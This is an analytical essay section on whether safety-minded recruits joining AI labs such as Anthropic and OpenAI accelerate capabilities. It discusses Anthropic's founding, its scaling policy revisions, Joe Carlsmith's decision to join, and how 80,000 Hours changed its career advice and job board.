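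Another contributor to the same collection thought averages were misleading because talent in AI is extremely concentrated, and top researchers and engineers "single handedly contribute to large amounts of total progress". In the ten-year example, someone who contributed as much as 100 ordinary researchers would bring AI forward by about two months. The two views are compatible if most hires have very little effect on progress and a few have an enormous one. In that case, a lab's reputation for safety could have little effect on progress for years, then a large effect once it attracted one of those few people.

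80,000 Hours rejects the argument that someone else would do the job anyway. It says a lab's offer is a reason to think the chosen candidate will do better work than the runner-up, and that high salaries and fast hiring suggest a serious shortage of talent. It adds that there is a common-sense moral case against doing harmful work oneself, even if the work would get done either way.

High pay is good evidence that a lab cannot easily replace someone, but weaker evidence that the field can't. Two labs bidding for the same engineer can drive her salary very high even if she would do much the same work at either. Fast hiring could equally mean that suitable people are easy to find. The runner-up for a job may go to a rival lab, so that the field gets both people, or may leave AI altogether.

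### A worked example

The pieces can be put together in a simple formula:

The extra capabilities labour equals the number of recruits multiplied by the share who would otherwise not do capabilities work at any lab, the share of their time that advances capabilities, and the share of that work that is not replaceable.

The inputs below are guesses, chosen to show how the result depends on them. They describe a hypothetical lab that has attracted 100 people through its reputation for safety.

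| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits | 100 | 100 |
| Would otherwise not do capabilities work at any lab | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Time that advances capabilities | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Not replaceable | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Extra full-time staff | 6 | about 45 |
| Share of a research staff of 2,000 | 0.3% | 2.2% |

A research staff of 2,000 is close to the average for the ten companies that Zeki Data tracked. If progress were proportional to staff, the lab would save about one day a year in the low case and about eight in the high case.

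The share of time spent on capabilities varies greatly between kinds of recruit. For alumni of safety programmes, even 0.3 looks high unless much of their safety research also improves products. It would be close to 1 for engineers who joined to build models and were reassured by a safety team. Samin's "dozens" at Anthropic, who he thinks would not have done this work elsewhere, belong to this second group. If dozens means 50, and between 0.4 and 0.8 of their work is irreplaceable, they amount to 20 to 40 extra staff, or 1% to 2% of 2,000. So the critics' best number implies a modest effect, at least while recruits are roughly average.

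Averages leave out exceptional people, though. One recruit worth 50 ordinary researchers would outweigh the whole high case.

Limited computing power may reduce how much new researchers speed up progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and if a lab's chips are already fully used, a new researcher partly takes them from colleagues. In that case, six more people would add less than 0.3% to progress. A researcher with unusually good judgement about which experiments to run would still be valuable, perhaps more so, because a wasted experiment does more harm when chips are scarce.

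AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that perhaps half of the people starting in AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The same is presumably true of many newcomers to capabilities work. As AI systems do more of the research, an ordinary recruit's hours should matter less, and the few people who decide what large numbers of AI agents work on could matter more. A formula that counts staff doesn't account for either change.

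### Anthropic's founding

The formula is least accurate for founders. In 2021 seven people left OpenAI to start Anthropic, a frontier lab that had raised billions by 2023. According to 80,000 Hours, their departure was linked to differences over safety. Even with every share set to 1, the formula counts them as only seven extra staff, or 0.35% of 2,000.

Dario Amodei's career is the strongest case for a large effect. He had a serious interest in safety, and he did influential capabilities work at OpenAI before he left, helping to create GPT-2, one of its early language models. In Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023), he said his group believed that models would keep improving, almost without limit, as they used more computing power, but that making them larger was not enough without alignment or safety. They trusted each other, wanted to work together and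 left to form a company around those ideas.

Without the second belief, Anthropic might not have been founded, and its people and money would have been spread differently. But the first belief would probably have kept the founders building larger models wherever they worked. If they had stayed at OpenAI, it would have kept some of its best researchers, and at least some of Anthropic's investors would have backed other AI companies. The founding therefore sped up the whole field by much less than Anthropic's total output would suggest. The effect could still easily exceed the 2.2% in the high case, because a new competitor can provoke its rivals in a way that 45 extra employees cannot.

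The case also only partly supports the recruiting argument. It shows that people who care about safety can greatly accelerate AI, but these people did so by starting a company, and they didn't need a safety team's publicity to bring them together.

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that, loosely speaking, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all grew out of efforts to get people working on catastrophic risks, and that if the labs are counted among the results, such efforts have probably done net harm. Habryka found this plausible but not obvious. He replied that anyone who counts harms that broadly must count benefits just as broadly, including a long public record of taking the danger seriously.

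The grantmaker doubted that the world would have gained much useful time without those efforts, and thought it would have understood the risks less well. She also expected future acceleration to be much smaller, because so much money and interest now goes into AI for other reasons. That is a good reason to expect less acceleration from the next hundred recruits than from the founders of 2021, who started their company when far fewer people believed that scaling would work.

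## Can joining a lab for safety do more good than harm?

A lab's reputation for safety may do more good than harm if it makes other labs more careful, even though it may also attract people who speed up AI. Anthropic's leaders describe this effect on other labs as a "race to the top". They see the recruiting effect as useful because losing good candidates pushes rivals to take safety more seriously.

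### How a race to the top would work

In a 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Dario Amodei said that one of Anthropic's earliest teams studied interpretability, and that this work often attracted recruits although it had no commercial use for three or four years. Amodei told the recruits to explain their choice to the companies they had turned down, and he said interpretability teams soon appeared elsewhere too. When rivals copy such a practice, Anthropic loses its advantage and has to find another good practice that they lack.

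This only works if the recruiting effect is fairly large, since a rival has little reason to set up a new team after losing a few candidates it could easily replace.

Safety teams could also spread in this way and still do harm. An engineer who trusts only one lab can work only there, and it may not have a job for her. If three rivals set up convincing safety teams, she has four possible employers. The number of conscientious people doing capabilities work may then rise across the industry, even though no lab has an advantage over the others any more. Amodei said that some companies copied Anthropic because they did not want to look irresponsible. A company with that motive has more need for its safety team to look good than to make discoveries.

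Amodei did not name any company that changed its plans or any recruit who delivered the message. His story is plausible, but it reflects well on the company he leads as chief executive.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Events after Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 are better documented. The policy required Anthropic to introduce stricter safeguards if its models became dangerous in particular ways, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon.

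80,000 Hours thinks the policy influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which created similar frameworks within a year. Anthropic (2026) makes the same claim and adds that some companies now use filters against bioweapons requests much like its own. It says the ideas in these voluntary policies helped inform laws in California and New York, as well as the European Union's code of practice for AI companies.

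The timing fits, though government pressure could also have produced some of the frameworks. Neither account mentions recruits. The policy is decent evidence that labs copy each other's safety practices, but it doesn't show that they do so to compete for staff.

In its original policy, Anthropic also promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call this version the policy's most significant update yet.

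Anthropic now separates what it will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but the goals aren't binding. It has also promised to report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

Anthropic says it made the change partly because it is hard to tell whether a model has become dangerous. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. It also blames a political climate hostile to regulation, and says that one company may not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cites a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

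These are reasonable grounds for not making such a promise. But Anthropic says it knew from the start that it probably could not provide some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards.

An Anthropic insider who defended the new version in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, pointed out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors made no similar commitments. The insider admitted that people could easily have got the impression of a binding promise. One commenter on the post said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

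If employees believed this, some applicants probably did too. As with OpenAI's promise of computing power, the commitment could attract people for years before anyone tested it. Anthropic behaved better than OpenAI, though. It introduced the stricter safeguards for its more capable models in May 2025 and announced the retreat openly. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he preferred that it admit this openly rather than break them silently later.

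So far, labs seem to have copied safety measures that didn't require large sacrifices. Anthropic says its stricter safeguards came at a reasonable cost. It could have lost the lead by pausing, and it dropped its promise to pause before having to keep it.

### Joe Carlsmith's reasons for joining

In November 2025, three months before that change, Carlsmith published his reasons for joining Anthropic. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and was about to help design Claude's character. He had a financial interest in the answer, since he would draw a salary from Anthropic and expected to receive shares in it. Even so, his post is one of the most useful defences of joining a lab, because he concedes so much to the other side.

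He puts the chance that the technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and believes Anthropic could play an important part in causing this. He doesn't think any company has an adequate plan for building AI far smarter than people. He says that in a wiser world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its competitors to try to build it.

He chose to go anyway mainly because labs can do some useful things better than outsiders can. They can study the most capable models, share evidence of danger and support regulation with technical authority. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that their value outweighs the harm of its contribution to the race. He feels worse about the world when he imagines it without Anthropic.

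He admits in his notes that this comparison is hard to make, because it requires imagining what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some would be building models at OpenAI, and others might be working for governments or independent research groups. He also says he is wary of any case for Anthropic that relies on it doing the right thing at great cost to its business. The later removal of the pause commitment supports his caution.

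Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic does not depend on the company being good for the world. He knows people who do valuable safety work at institutions he thinks are more likely than Anthropic to be harmful, and he believes they are right to be there. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody should ever work for a harmful company. But it doesn't fully answer critics who fear that his presence will make other people comfortable joining to do capabilities work, since they can have that fear even if they accept that his own work is useful.

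He sees that danger, and he published partly to show how limited his endorsement of Anthropic is, so that people don't trust the company too much because he works there. But many more people will probably hear that someone known for worrying about AI risk has joined than will read his reservations. He also acknowledges that he feels more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some competitors because of its attitude to safety.

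He also grants that Anthropic may already employ too much of the AI safety community's talent, which could encourage groupthink and make people reluctant to criticise the company. He has no real answer to this and says he is mostly "biting the bullet". He believes his particular job would be notably less valuable elsewhere. That may well be true of someone who specialises in the values of AI models, but most recruits could not make the same claim.

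One reader commented that the post read like a full justification for not working at Anthropic. Others asked what would make it right for the company to leave the race, and whether its investors would replace Amodei if he tried. Carlsmith had written that the time to leave might come, and that he wished he were more confident that Anthropic would act on it.

The sharpest criticism concerned Carlsmith's shares. A commenter argued that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune if it is judged unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He planned to accept the shares for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and freedom, and to reconsider later. An Anthropic employee said that the value of their own shares hardly affected their decisions, and another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences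 them.

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, and Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, wrote that the company now employs many new multimillionaires and some billionaires. Some of their money may pay for good work, as several employees have pledged or planned. But staff also stand to lose more money if they push for anything that would hurt the share price.

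### How 80,000 Hours changed its advice

Carlsmith was deciding only for himself, but 80,000 Hours advises thousands of people. For its anonymous survey on capabilities jobs, it asked the 22 people it thought would be best informed. Eleven replied, and they disagreed widely. 80,000 Hours had chosen people it knew held a range of views, so the replies don't show how common each view is among experts.

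One contributor thought that the harm of hastening AI completely outweighed the benefits of having influence inside a lab. The contributor imagined a safety problem that would take 20 years to solve without advanced AI to study, or ten years with it, in a world that would survive for only five years after such AI arrived. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years, so they would need ten years beforehand to solve the other half. Hastening AI would leave them less time before it arrived, and they could not make up that time afterwards.

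Another contributor thought that a junior engineer would probably gain enough skill at a lab to outweigh the harm, even if capabilities work is quite bad. A third favoured taking such jobs to learn, but only for people who keep friends outside the lab who worry about AI. For people who wanted to lobby colleagues about the risks, the third contributor recommended senior capabilities jobs but not junior ones.

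80,000 Hours was fairly open to these jobs in its own review, published in June 2023. The version it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, mentioned non-safety roles in its full title. In *Should you work at a leading AI company?*, the charity wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "seem reasonably inclined towards safety". It thought speeding up capabilities was probably harmful overall, but guessed that it was right to sometimes recommend jobs that might do so.

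In May 2024, the month the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, 80,000 Hours decided to revise its 2023 review of working at AI labs. It published the new version that August. 80,000 Hours said that the events of the previous year had made it more concerned about working for these companies. The new version keeps the old verdict, "it's complicated", but has a longer list of jobs to avoid. It advises readers to avoid most jobs at a lab, including those in sales, design and operations, unless they feel "awesome" about the company's leaders.

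80,000 Hours also became less hopeful about changing a lab from within. In 2023 it listed the chance to shape a lab's approach to safety among the main advantages of working there. In the revised review, it warns that wanting to influence the culture "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job. This weakens the argument that safety-minded staff make their colleagues more careful, though 80,000 Hours still thinks they can, especially at smaller companies.

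80,000 Hours' *Updates to our research about AI risk and careers* (2024) reported that even people with similar views about the risks disagreed a lot. Mowshowitz had told the charity on its podcast that its guidelines were "very wrong". He was happy for people to do real safety work at a lab, but thought it indefensible to help build dangerous systems at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain experience or influence. A commenter on the revised review took the opposite view, suggesting that a safety-conscious person in a capabilities job might cooperate more with the safety team and raise concerns that someone else would ignore. If that happens often, some of the people critics worry about are doing good, but nobody offered evidence of how often it happens.

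80,000 Hours has a financial connection to this question. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. She owns shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours discloses this in a note to its current review, whereas the 2023 version mentioned only that Karnofsky had co-founded the funder. This is a good reason to check the charity's judgements about particular companies, though its general advice on lab jobs has become more cautious since 2023.

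### The job board

In a May 2023 email, Remmelt complained that many people look at the 80,000 Hours job board without reading the review. The board described its jobs, which included IT support at OpenAI and product management at Anthropic, as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. He guessed that more than half of its users knew little about the labs' records. 80,000 Hours removed one of the jobs he had flagged, a software post that looked more focused on capabilities than it had at first.

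Remmelt published his complaint in February 2024. Benjamin Hilton, who had written the 2023 review, replied that working in a lab could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", which was why the board listed them. A colleague added that the labs' entries had linked to the review since the previous June, but that the links had recently disappeared by accident.

Another commenter asked whether the charity's good reputation was making the labs look better. This is an indirect form of the recruiting effect, since an engineer may trust a lab because an organisation devoted to doing good advertises its jobs. A warning beside each job would reduce the problem, but probably not remove it.

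In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board*, Raemon (July 2024) argued against listing OpenAI's jobs because the company had broken its promise to the Superalignment team and had used secret agreements to stop former employees from criticising it. Raemon accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they would need unusual skill and knowledge of the company, which a public job board can't select for.

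Conor Barnes, who runs the board, replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI, but that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. Since the news about OpenAI that spring, he had listed only its information security and direct safety jobs. He argued that even a reckless lab should have good security, because the world is worse off if someone steals its models.

Raemon then asked how Barnes would recognise a capabilities job labelled as safety. Raemon thought there was a 60% chance that one OpenAI alignment job on the board was mostly capabilities work. Barnes said he already left out some jobs for this reason, and would reconsider a team that published no relevant safety research for about a year. That test is sensible, but a recruit could do capabilities work for the whole year before the team failed it.

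Barnes also changed OpenAI's entry, which had said that the charity recommended specific positions, to say that it posted them. For all three labs, he replaced "considerations" with "concerns about doing harm".

By late 2026, 80,000 Hours had applied the restriction to every major lab on its job board. It listed 39 jobs at Anthropic, 28 at Google DeepMind and 28 at OpenAI, and marked all three labs as "AI safety, policy & security roles only". The critics have therefore largely won the argument about product and support jobs, but they have not persuaded 80,000 Hours to stop sending people to the labs.

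The board has meanwhile become more focused on AI. In July 2026 it stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change, because Barnes thought rapid progress in AI had made work on AI risks far more urgent. About 88% of its users were already clicking only or mostly on AI-related jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board*. The change may send more experienced people to the labs, but it may also help the nonprofits and government bodies that also advertise on the board.

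### The loss of independent experts

Critics also say that years of advice to join labs have drained universities and governments of experts who could judge the companies independently. This would do harm even if no recruit ever advanced capabilities. A regulator that can't find anyone who understands how labs train their models has to rely on what the labs choose to tell it.

80,000 Hours now recommends government institutes, think tanks, nonprofits and academic groups as alternatives, and says there are many more good jobs outside the labs than there used to be. It acknowledges that governments struggle to recruit because they can't pay as much. Its job board lists 95 jobs at the three labs and only 29 under the British and American governments, and some of those 29 have nothing to do with AI. But it also lists 26 American policy fellowships and many jobs at nonprofits.

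Labs also recruit directly from universities. In autumn 2026 Anthropic invited professors in quantitative subjects, among others, to spend between six weeks and six months on its research, with no background in machine learning required. It offered pay equivalent to $350,000 to $500,000 a year. It aims for every participant to be able to continue in AI research full-time, at Anthropic or elsewhere. A physicist who accepts may add to the world's supply of safety researchers, but a computer scientist who was already studying AI risk at a university would mostly be moving from independent work to a company.

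Returning to independent work after joining a lab can be difficult. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may distrust someone who has worked for a lab, especially if they still own shares in it. Nobody seems to have counted how many experts have left independent work for the labs, or how many have returned.
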